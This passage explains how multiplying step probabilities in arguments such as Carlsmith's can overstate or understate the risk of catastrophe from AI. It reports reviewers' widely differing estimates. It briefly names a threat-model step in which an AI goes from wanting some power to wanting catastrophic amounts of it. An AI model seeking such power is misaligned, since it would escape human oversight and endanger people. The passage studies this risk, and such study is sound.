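Multiplying the probabilities of each step can overstate the risk too. A list may leave out a step that would lower the total, and Thorstad would say that it usually omits the step from wanting some power to wanting catastrophic amounts of it. People also hesitate to write down very small numbers. If a sceptic believes that one step has a one-in-a-thousand chance but writes 5 percent because that already feels low, the product is fifty times too high. The method can also produce a high estimate when an author lists the steps needed for survival instead of the steps that lead to disaster. If humanity must get five things right and has a 90 percent chance with each, its chance of survival is only 59 percent, which leaves a 41 percent chance of disaster.

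The direction of the error therefore depends partly on whether the author splits up catastrophe or safety. Carlsmith's list still helps locate disagreements, because his reviewers could assign their own probabilities to the same premises. Their overall estimates were more than 77 percent for Nate Soares, 3.5 percent for Tarsney, and 0.00002 percent, or one in five million, for Thorstad. All three had read the argument closely, so unfamiliarity of the kind Field found can't explain the gap.
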